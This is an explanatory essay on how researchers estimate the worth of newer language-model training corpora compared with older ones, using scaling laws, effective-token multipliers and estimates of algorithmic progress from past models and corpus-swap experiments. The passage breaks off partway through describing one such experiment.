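# Measuring data progress: how much new training text is worth compared with old

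## What it means for new training text to be worth more

Data progress is the year-by-year improvement in how much a language model gains from each unit of its training text. A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and between 2019 and 2026 they changed how they gather and clean that writing. A model trained on a recent collection usually does better than a model of the same size trained on an equal amount of older text. Researchers measure the gap by how much old text it would take to produce an equally good model. If 100 billion units of new text work as well as 300 billion units of old text, the new text is worth three times as much per unit.

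The worth of new training text matters in practice because text is getting scarce relative to computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) uses growth rates of about 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for the compute developers spend on pretraining. If each new token is worth several old ones, the shortage arrives later. How much later depends on what "worth" means, and there are several ways to get that definition wrong.

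### Tokens, loss and compute

Language models process text in units called tokens. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. English tokens average four to five bytes, and a byte is roughly one typed character. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assumes about 0.75 English words per token in its table *training tokens per parameter*.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this guess with the token that did come next, then adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights, often billions of them) to make the guess slightly better. Loss measures how bad the guesses are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over many tokens.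 A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Because a model can memorise text it has trained on, researchers measure held-out loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training.

An epoch is one full pass over a body of text. Four epochs over 10 billion unique tokens make 40 billion training tokens, but after enough repetition, repeated text is generally worth less than fresh text.

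Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and estimate it as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the correction takes about four more, which gives the factor of six.

Training text from the web starts out messy. A crawler follows links across the web and saves the pages as code. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, publishes such crawls for anyone to use. Extraction software then strips out the markup, menus and cookie notices, ideally leaving only the article. Deduplication removes copies, and filters discard what looks useless, using either fixed rules or a trained classifier. The resulting collection of text is called a corpus. These steps have changed a lot. The essay *pretraining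 progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, contrasts two corpora. OpenWebText, from 2019, has about 9 billion tokens and was made only from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, was made from crawls of the whole web, filtered with a classifier trained to predict which pages improve a model.

### The scaling law

Loss falls with model size and with training text in a regular way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted the results with a formula that the field now calls the Chinchilla law, after the model that they built with its help:

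L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor with unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the added loss from having a finite model, and it shrinks as N grows. The term B/D^b is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. Researchers fit the constants A, B, a and b to measurements, and the values are specific to the corpus and training method that produced those measurements.

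Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published figure and traced errors in the first published constants to rounding and to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2085 and b = 0.366. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these constants give a loss of about 1.97, which is the sum of the floor of 1.817, 0.081 for the finite model and 0.075 for the finite text. Doubling the text would reduce only the last term, by 22%.

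With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text, and some split in between gives the lowest loss. With the corrected constants, this compute-optimal split is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio varies as C^((a−b)/(a+b)), where C is the compute budget. The exponents a and b are nearly equal, so the ratio barely changes with budget.

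### Reading the value off the old text's curve

Suppose a team trains a model on new text and wants to know what that text was worth. It first trains models of the same size on several different amounts of a reference corpus, an older corpus tied to a stated year, and draws the curve of loss against tokens. Then it takes the loss that the new text produced, finds the same loss on the curve, and reads off the number of tokens. That number is the effective tokens of the new text. Divided by the tokens actually used, it gives the data multiplier. If the multiplier goes from 1 to 3 over six years, data progress has run at about 20% a year. (Statistical studies of past models build this growth in from the start and let effective data rise exponentially with the calendar year.)

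With the scaling law in hand, the reading-off is a line of algebra:

effective tokens = (B / (L − E − A/N^a))^(1/b)

With the constants above for the reference corpus, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion reference tokens has a loss of 1.817 (the floor) + 0.357 (the model term) + 0.356 (the data term) = 2.530. Suppose the same model trained on 20 billion tokens of new text instead reaches a loss of 2.450 on the same test text. Subtracting the floor and the model term leaves 0.276, which is what the data term would be at 40 billion reference tokens, so the new text has a multiplier of 2.

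In the same example, no amount of reference text can bring this model's loss below 1.817 + 0.357 = 2.174. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) makes this point about the law in general. If the new text gave a loss of 2.17, no amount of reference text would be equivalent to it.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) originally developed the method in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* to measure how much a model's earlier training on English helps it with computer code. They trained some models on Python from scratch and others on English first and then Python, and compared their loss on held-out Python. They defined "effective data transferred" as the additional Python, in characters, that a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss as the model trained on English first. For a model with 40 million parameters trained on 300,000 characters of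 Python, the English was worth about a thousand times that much Python.

Hernandez and colleagues also defined an "effective data multiplier". When Python was scarce, the multiplier rose with model size N as N^0.38 and fell with the amount of Python D as D^−0.82, so ten times more Python cut it by a factor of 6.6. For small models with plenty of Python, the multiplier dropped below one, meaning the English text had become a handicap, an effect they named ossification.

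Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, put the inversion in the form now in use. They had 4 million tokens of scarce target text (mathematics, code or instructions) and ample web text from C4, a corpus whose makers had removed computer code by deleting every page containing a curly bracket. They trained a model of 150 million parameters with a plain reference procedure on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens, and fitted a curve of the form L = aD^b + c, where L is the loss and D is the number of target tokens. To score any other procedure, they find the number of target tokens at which the reference curve reaches the same loss. They then compare two procedures by the ratio of these numbers. Their best result from mixing web text back in during a separate final stage of training on the target text was an improvement of 1.87×, which means that the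 ordinary procedure would have needed 1.87 times as much target text to do equally well.

Kotha and Liang compare training procedures on the same text, but their method can also compare texts. If we hold the procedure fixed and train once on 2019 text and once on 2025 text, the same ratio is the data multiplier of the newer corpus.

How far the ratio can be trusted depends mostly on the curve. Kotha and Liang stay within the range of token counts they trained on, which is safe. Chai and Xiong (2026), who trace their inversion to Hernandez and colleagues, go further in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* and interpolate between measured losses instead of using a fitted formula, because a tiny error in loss becomes a large error in tokens where the curve is flat. In the example above, measuring the loss 0.01 too low inflates the effective tokens by 8% at 20 billion tokens and by 57% at 2 trillion.

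The choice of formula can matter even more than the noise. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tests an extra training objective in which the model also trains on text with some tokens masked out, and estimates how much more unique text the baseline would need to match it in the limit of very large models. At 200 million unique tokens, the same experiment gives 1.06×, 1.34×, 1.40× or 1.47×, depending on which of four formulas describes the baseline. The lowest figure comes from the Chinchilla law, which fits these runs poorly. Its additive form implies that the gap in loss between two amounts of text is the same for small and large models, but the measured gap widened as the models grew. The best-fitting formula, which lets model size (N) and amount of text (D) interact, has less than a third of the Chinchilla law's error and gives 1.34×.

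Other work from 2026 supports this. *Skaling* (2026) also couples model size and text, and it more than halves the additive law's error when extrapolating to more tokens on a large public grid of training runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the additive law's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs grows. The 2022 law is therefore still a good guide to splitting a budget and useful for explaining the idea, but a multiplier obtained by extrapolating it far beyond the data deserves suspicion.

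### From a data multiplier to a compute multiplier

Many studies report savings in compute rather than text. A compute multiplier is the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls. Under one simple assumption, the compute multiplier equals the text multiplier.

The assumption is that the new text acts like q times as much old text, for every model size and every quantity. Training on D new tokens then gives

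L = E + A/N^a + B/(qD)^b

Substituting D' for qD gives the old formula with D' in place of D. Multiplying both sides of the budget constraint C = 6ND by q gives qC = 6N(qD) = 6ND'. A developer with compute C and the new text therefore faces the same minimisation as a developer with compute qC and the old text, and both have the same best achievable loss. Text that is worth q times as much per token saves a factor of exactly q in compute.

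If new text is worth q times as much per token as old text, training to a given loss takes q times less compute, even though better text shrinks only one of the two penalties. A model of fixed size N that needs D tokens of old text needs only D/q tokens of new text, so its training compute falls from 6ND to 6ND/q. The same reasoning applies beyond the additive law, to any formula or benchmark score in which the new text enters only as qD. It assumes that fresh text does not run out, and it excludes the compute used to filter or rewrite the corpus.

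Experiments can test one consequence of the derivation, that someone who gets better text should also change the split between model size and data. With q = 4 and the constants above, the best model for a given budget is about twice as large and trains on about half as many actual tokens, so the ratio falls from 20 tokens per parameter to about 5. Besiroglu and colleagues mention that Bi and colleagues (2024) similarly found a lower ratio to be optimal on higher-quality text.

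Another comparison of corpora appears to contradict this finding. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 88 models on each of six corpora, some mostly English prose and one entirely code, and found that the compute-optimal model size was roughly the same for all six. A pure data multiplier cannot produce that pattern. However, they tested each model on text from its own corpus, so the training text and the test text changed together, and the two findings may not conflict. Nobody has settled how good an approximation a constant q is.

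### Why there may be no single number

Epoch AI describes a compute multiplier as a sideways shift on a graph of capability against training compute, where better software moves the line to the left. One number describes the whole shift if the new line is parallel to the old one, but if the slopes differ, the size of the shift depends on where one measures it. In Epoch AI's example, which concerns model design, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

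The same happens with text when the new corpus has its own exponent b' and constant B'. Setting the two data terms equal, with the floor and the model term unchanged, gives

q(D) = (B/B')^(1/b) × D^(b'/b − 1)

The multiplier depends on D, the amount of text, unless the new exponent b' equals the old exponent b. With every thousandfold increase in D, the multiplier doubles if b' is 10% larger than b and halves if it is 10% smaller. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found differences this large when they compared pairs of their six corpora, with exponent ratios between 0.88 and 1.13.

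A changed floor is a bigger problem. The next table uses the constants from the worked example to compare a corpus with a constant multiplier of 2, one with a 10% larger exponent, and one that differs from the reference only in its floor, which is 0.05 lower.

| Tokens of new text | Constant multiplier | Exponent 10% larger | Floor lower by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 200 billion | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
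| 2 trillion | 2 | 3.2 | 48 |
| 20 trillion | 2 | 4.0 | no finite value |

The three corpora look similar at 20 billion tokens, which is already large for an academic experiment, but they differ greatly at 2 trillion. Beyond about 4.3 trillion tokens, no amount of reference text matches the corpus with the lower floor.

A floor difference of 0.05 is hard to detect, since the standard error on E in the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues is 0.03, from 240 runs. Kim and colleagues fitted curves for three training procedures on one corpus and got exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and floors between 1.89 and 1.96. Because these values nearly agree, they infer, while acknowledging noise, that their gains in data efficiency are constant at all scales. When floors and exponents match exactly, the gain is the old numerator divided by the new one, all raised to the power 1/b. (Kim and colleagues print the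 fraction inverted, but their own definition gives this order.) *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reuses the approach and assumes that the exponent and floor are stable across samples of the corpus. That assumption is reasonable for samples of a single corpus but much less safe for corpora made six years apart by different methods, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) treats a separate slope and floor for each dataset as the normal case.

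Treating new text as worth a constant multiple of old text is reasonable if poor text is good text plus random noise. By statistical theory, each observation then carries less information, so a noisy sample is equivalent to a smaller clean one. On these grounds, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, build a quality factor into the scaling law, with effective data equal to dataset size D times a function of quality. But noise is only part of the difference between a web corpus from 2019 and one made in 2025, because they also differ in subject matter.

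### What a gigabyte is worth

A gigabyte of text, or a billion bytes, holds about 0.22 billion tokens, assuming 4.5 bytes per token. That is about 167 million English words, enough for well over a thousand novels. If we also assume that the text comes from a new corpus with a data multiplier of 3, it is worth about 0.67 billion effective tokens, as many tokens as 3 gigabytes of the reference corpus contain.

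The worth of a new gigabyte is stated in effective tokens rather than as a drop in loss because the drop depends on how much text the model already has. In the example with 20 billion reference tokens, one more gigabyte of the same text lowers the loss by about 0.0014. The same gigabyte added to 2 trillion tokens lowers it by less than three millionths. Its worth in effective tokens does not shrink in this way as the rest of the corpus grows, at least while the multiplier is constant.

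The conversion from bytes to tokens also depends on the language and on the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. In Epoch AI's table, a token equals one word in Chinese and 0.75 words in English. Studies that compare corpora should use the same tokeniser throughout, as *pretraining progress is mostly data* does, or count in bytes.

A worse confusion comes from the word "gigabyte", which can mean a gigabyte of finished corpus or a gigabyte of the raw text that went into the filters. Raw text here means what remains after extraction, before deduplication and filtering. If a strict modern filter keeps 10% of it, one raw gigabyte becomes 0.022 billion tokens, worth 0.067 billion effective tokens at a multiplier of 3. If a laxer, older filter kept 30%, it would have turned the same raw gigabyte into 0.067 billion reference tokens, which have the same total value. In this example,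 text has become three times as valuable per finished gigabyte but no more valuable per raw gigabyte. In general, the raw multiplier equals the finished multiplier times the ratio of the new filter's yield to the old filter's, where yield is the share of raw text that a filter keeps.

Both figures are valid, but they serve different purposes. A developer who has far more web text than compute cares about the value of a finished gigabyte, because better text makes each training step more effective. Once compute outgrows the supply of text, the value of a raw gigabyte matters instead, and a filter that raises quality by discarding most of the web may not help. The yields in this example are invented and were chosen to cancel out, which real yields may not do.

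### Which test to measure by

The discussion so far has assumed that loss is measured on the same test text, but researchers usually measure it on a random held-out slice of the training corpus. This works well for comparing two procedures on one corpus, as Kotha and Liang do, but it fails for comparing two corpora because the models are then tested on different text. Product listings and boilerplate are easy to predict, so a model trained and tested on them gets a low loss even though it has little use. A model trained and tested on mathematics papers gets a higher loss because they are harder to predict.

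The obvious fix is to test every model on the same text. If the tokenisers differ, researchers must also convert the loss to bits per byte, since loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. The result then depends on which text they choose, because a training corpus that resembles it has an advantage. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested their models on text from the other corpora in the set and, for each combination, estimated a floor, the lowest loss a model could reach with unlimited parameters and data. The floor depended on the training corpus as well as the test text. By extrapolation, even at that limit, a model trained on one corpus would predict another much less well than a model trained directly on it. They saw this even between SlimPajama and the SmolLM Corpus, two broad and seemingly similar collections. As models trained on ordinary web prose got better at predicting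 English, their improvement on pure code slowed sharply.

A common test set taken from either the 2019 or the 2025 corpus will therefore favor the corpus it came from. Because this bias shifts the floor, the resulting multiplier will also change with scale, as in the last column of the table.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* avoids the problem by comparing corpora on test scores instead of loss. It scores models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, then finds the compute needed to reach a given score with each corpus and reports the ratio. This ratio is a compute multiplier, and converting it to a data multiplier requires the argument about q above.

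Benchmarks are closer to what people want from a model, and they aren't drawn from either corpus. They are also noisy, which is why the experiment repeats its training runs with different random seeds. They give no signal for models too small to beat chance, which is partly why Kotha and Liang, whose models had 150 million parameters, used loss instead. Results also depend on the benchmark's subject. According to the essay, tests of coding or problem-solving would have produced very different figures and favored different ways of preparing text. Part of the gain on any benchmark may simply come from training text that looks more like its questions, an effect described in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. For a related reason, Epoch AI suspects that benchmark-based estimates of software progress are somewhat too high.

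Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a compromise that should be more common. They measure a model's loss on the text of the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, rather than whether it picks the right option. This loss changes smoothly with scale, whereas accuracy stays at chance and then jumps, so researchers can fit a curve to the loss and invert that curve even for small models. They still have to choose the subject matter of the questions, and that choice can change which corpus does better, since each corpus has its own curve relating training loss to loss on the answers.

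## Estimates from the record of past models

Few people trained models on old and new text side by side while the text was improving, but papers on hundreds of language models since 2012 give the number of parameters and training tokens, the date of publication and a score on some standard test. Newer models often beat older ones that used as much compute, and researchers can express the improvement as a compute multiplier.

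Researchers usually can't observe better methods directly, so they estimate them as the gain in capability that extra training compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, by subtracting the growth in labour and machinery from the growth in output. The unexplained gain in capability, called software progress, includes the effects of both better text and better methods. Its size is uncertain, and the split between text and methods is even more uncertain.

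### Effective data as a function of the year

The standard version of the method for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which adapted it from earlier work on image recognition. The researchers gathered about 410 models from 226 papers, and 231 of the models had all the information they needed. The scores came from three standard test texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which are made of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. The papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a perplexity of 20 is a loss of about 3.0.

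Ho and colleagues start from the Chinchilla law and let both of its inputs gain value with the calendar:

N_eff = N × exp(α'(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × exp(β'(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and α' and β' are constant rates of progress for model size and for data. Substituting N_eff and D_eff for N and D gives a formula for any model's loss based on its size, its number of training tokens and its publication year. The team then fitted the constants to the recorded losses, trying around 90 variants. In their preferred one, each test text has its own A and B, and they set the floor E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

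In the first version of the paper, from March 2024, the fitted constants imply a β' of 0.9. Each passing year then multiplies the value of a token by e^0.9, or 2.46, and the value doubles about every nine months. Take 2019 as the reference year and consider a model from 2023 trained on 10 billion tokens:

D_eff = 10 billion × exp(0.9 × 4) = 366 billion

If β' measured only the quality of text, this would be a data multiplier of 37 after four years.

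Compute is proportional to N times D, so the two rates add. The same fit puts α' at only about 0.06, so the total is 0.96 a year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues' own median, from refitting the formula to resampled data, is 8.4 months, and their headline figure is "approximately every 8 months", or 2.8× a year. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply a reduction of about 22,000× in the compute needed, while the physical compute used for leading models grew roughly a millionfold. They point out that no comparison in their dataset shows a reduction of even 10,000×.

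The confidence interval around the eight-month estimate widened between versions. In March 2024 it ran from 5 to 14 months, or 1.8× to 5.3× a year. In the conference version, later in 2024, Ho and colleagues give 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. Anson Ho, reviewing the field for Epoch AI in 2026, attributes the change to updated data. (He also mentions a bug in the code, which Parker Whitfill found and which barely changed the numbers.) But the narrow interval also came from the preferred formula alone, whereas the wide one pools the results of many formulas. For the preferred formula alone, the conference version still gives 3.3 to 11.3 months. Much of the added width therefore reflects doubt about which formula to use, and more data of the same kind may not remove it.

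### What β' absorbs

β' covers everything that lets a model reach a lower loss from the same number of tokens, not only better data. This includes better network designs, better optimisers (the rules by which the training program adjusts the weights) and longer context, which lets the model look further back in the text when it predicts. Ho and colleagues roughly calculate that longer context alone may have lowered loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as all the progress they measured. They say their model cannot separate the effects of better text and better use of text. Many of the early models in the record also trained only on the training portion that came with the test, so better web corpora did not contribute to progress among those models.

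The contribution of text could still be large. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison using a 1.3-billion-parameter model with GPT-3's design. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, while keeping the total amount of training text fixed, cut the model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of progress cuts perplexity by about 10%, so this change was worth nearly four years of progress. Most of the gain probably came from adding text that resembled the test, but a fit like theirs would include all of it in the estimate of progress.

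The split between α' and β' is also uncertain. Each model provides only one loss value, and developers have tended to increase model size and data while improving their methods. When a recent model does better than expected from its size and token count, the fit can explain this by shrinking either the model term or the data term. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to 1,000 resampled versions of their data and found that whenever one yearly rate was high, the other was low. The sum of the two rates was positive in about 95% of the fits. In the March version, neither rate alone was significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

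In the conference version, the point estimate of β' rises from 0.9 to 1.27, or about 3.5× a year, and the multiplier after four years rises from 37 to 159. Adding a separate term for the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, raised β' to 2.9, or 18× a year. That same fit implausibly implies that each parameter loses a third of its value every year.

Nearly all the progress in the preferred fit is on the data side, but Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls this "pretty weak evidence" that better text was responsible. The intervals are very wide, and small changes to the optimisation that fits the curve sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters. The estimate of total progress was much more stable. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), which used the method earlier, found instead that better algorithms for recognising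 images eased the shortage of compute more than the shortage of data.

Even if the estimates are taken at face value, data efficiency explains little of the improvement from one famous model to the next. Ho and colleagues divided the improvement among factors using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Data efficiency accounted for 7% of the improvement between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, and more parameters and more tokens accounted for nearly all the rest.

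### Newer estimates from benchmark scores

Later studies use benchmarks instead of loss. But a benchmark stops being informative once most models score near the top, often within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Models tested only on easy benchmarks can be compared with models tested only on hard ones because other models were tested on both.

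To estimate software progress from capability, they assume that capability equals k × ln(compute) + b, where b represents software quality. They estimate k within three families of Meta's Llama models, assuming that all models in a family share a training recipe, and get an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

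These estimates all depend on k, which is estimated from twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives an estimate of 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×. Statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×. The method also assumes that a year of progress produces savings by the same factor at every scale.

Aaron Scher used a more direct method in 2025, which Ho's review for Epoch AI calls "lines on a graph". He fixed a level of capability, found the models that reached it with less and less compute, and drew a line through them. This measures catch-up, the speed at which developers learn to match an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier, since followers know the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Scher's median is 16× a year, and his overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

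Lines fitted to a handful of points can give badly wrong estimates. One of Scher's capability levels gives 30,000× a year. Ho's review has a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute, which works out to 5^12, or about 244 million×, a year. The estimate also depends on the level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months.

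| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.5–64× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher, as listed by Epoch AI | Catch-up at fixed capability | 16× | 2–200× |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | All stages of training, by judgement | 10× | 2–50× |

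Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, and others are one person's estimate of their own uncertainty. All of them contain the 2× to 6× a year that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes from a 2024 study. The newer figures also include some gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and to reason, so they measure the value of pretraining text less directly than the older ones do.

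### Developers with unequal software

The fits described so far all treat software quality as a function of the date, so they assign the same β' to a careful laboratory and a careless one that publish in the same month. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) shows that this can bias the estimates as well as add noise. He writes the scaling law with two hidden quality factors, one multiplying N and one multiplying D, and points out that a developer's choice of compute may depend on them.

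Suppose the developers with the best software in any given year also use the most compute. Both help their models do well, but the fit includes only compute, so it overestimates compute's effect. A year's improvement then appears to be worth less compute, and the estimate of progress is too low. If the developers with the best software use less compute than their rivals, the estimate is too high. In his review, Ho accepts the criticism and says that growth might be as much as nine times slower than he and his colleagues estimated. Dividing the exponential rate by nine would reduce growth from 3× a year to about 1.13×.

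One remedy is to give each developer its own quality term. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used training compute, release period and developer to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and treated whatever was left as specific to the model.

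Shared progress over the whole period came to 7.5×, or about 3.5× a year measured from the middle of the first release period to the middle of the last. Developers differed by much more, up to 61×. Among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Compute still accounted for 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models.

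Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets as part of a developer's "secret sauce", along with fine-tuning methods, larger models used as teachers and engineering skill, so their estimates don't isolate the value of text. The largest developer effect, 61×, belongs to Microsoft, whose small Phi models trained heavily on synthetic text, so it is reasonable to suspect that data explains a good part of it. But textbook-like synthetic text also resembles the exam questions that make up MMLU-Pro, and the 61× may partly reflect that resemblance.

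This result weakens the idea that tokens gain value at a single rate over time. Two models from the same company differ 41-fold, so the date is a poor guide to how much either one gained from its text.

### Better text or larger scale

A remainder of 10× a year is suspiciously fast. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho remarks in a review for Epoch AI that the two designs do not look a million times different. There are two current explanations, with quite different implications for the value of text.

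The first is that most of the gain comes from better data. The researcher Beren Millidge argued this in August 2025, and Ho's review calls his argument the best case for it. Millidge observes that developers have moved from barely curated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also pay a lot for it. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars. Synthetic text, as in the Phi models, can give a small model abilities that would otherwise take far more compute.

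These grounds are not equally strong. Spending shows that developers believe in better data, but it does not measure what they get for the money, and part of it buys expert-written answers and practice environments for post-training, not text for pretraining. Targeted text certainly raises scores on the targeted tasks, but it might do little for anything else. The gains from synthetic text are real, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute that the teacher model used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to have learned from a larger teacher and still finds progress of 6× a year, so teaching by larger models cannot explain all of it. Millidge's account also suits the past few years much better than the 2010s, while the record that Ho and colleagues fitted begins with models that had no web corpus and ends in 2023.

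The rival explanation is that a few methods yield larger gains as compute grows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) first removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM (the recurrent network that was standard before it), together reduced it by 7.9×. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, so the improvements overlap.

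That is far below 22,000×. The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformers had the steeper curve, which Epoch AI uses as its example of a gain that grows with compute. Extrapolating to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large training budget in 2023, the team estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth 352×. The Chinchilla result, which led developers to train smaller models on more tokens, contributed another 3.7×, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

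The remainder can therefore grow even when methods have not improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the state of the methods. As long as A stays larger than T, doubling compute quadruples capability. The usual calculation, which divides capability by compute, would then show software becoming twice as good even though A had not changed.

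Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of reference can have the same effect. Their example is a series of ever larger models that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary Transformers. If newer corpora change the slope of the scaling curve, a data multiplier tied to a 2019 corpus could mislead in the same way.

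The experiment is useful here because both kinds of network trained on the same corpus, C4, so the difference in slope cannot come from better text. Its weakness is that it extrapolates a long way. The largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, four orders of magnitude less than the budget in question. When the team varied the gap between the two slopes by 25% either way, holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The total has also changed between versions; *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes 6,930×.

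Scale dependence also fits recent history poorly. Ho's review notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain and methods that help only with more compute cannot. Ho concludes that both explanations matter, though he is not sure that either fits the numbers. That seems right, with scale explaining more of the progress before 2023 and data explaining more of it since.

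### The room left for data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They considered a figure from a comparison of web corpora by Li and colleagues (2024), in which most older corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another in compute efficiency, but judged it too uncertain to include. The 3,360× therefore excludes any gains from better text, which could account for at most the remainder of the 22,000×.

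The remainder is a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues name data selection as one possible source, along with better tokenisers, small innovations they missed and error in their own slopes. If better text accounted for all of it, data progress would have run at about 23% a year from 2014 to 2023. If tokenisers account for the 1.68× that the team found in the literature, 16% a year is left. The uncertainty in the slopes makes both figures unreliable. At the low end of the team's range, the remainder grows to 45×, or 53% a year, and at the high end the methods alone explain more than the whole 22,000×, leaving nothing for text.

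On the other reading of the same record, in which β' reflects only the quality of text, data progress would have run at 146% a year in the first version of the fit and about 255% in the second. The record is compatible with either reading, and with no data progress at all. It does set a loose upper limit. If methods did not get worse, text cannot have improved faster than software as a whole, which improved perhaps severalfold a year.

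Adding more models would make the estimate of total progress more precise, but it wouldn't do much to show how that progress splits between data and other sources. The fits include the number of training tokens but not how those tokens were chosen. Developers who adopted better text usually adopted better methods and larger budgets at about the same time, so the three rise together in the record. Separating them requires an experiment that changes the text and holds everything else fixed, as *pretraining progress is mostly data* does.

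## Experiments that swap old and new corpora

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published one such experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public training recipe (the network design, optimiser, starting weights and learning-rate schedule) and one public corpus, then trained small models on combinations of these recipes and corpora. Going from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, while going from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

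At small scale and on one kind of test, the experiment supports Beren Millidge's argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data has helped far more than most recent improvements in method. But the two gains overlap heavily, and converting 12.0 into an amount of text requires an assumption that may well be wrong.

### How Patel and Han ran it

The 2019 recipe comes from GPT-2 and the 2025 recipe from OLMo-2, an open model by the research institute Ai2. Between the two, developers changed how the network keeps track of word order, replaced its activation functions, and added normalisation steps that keep training stable. The corpora range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb.

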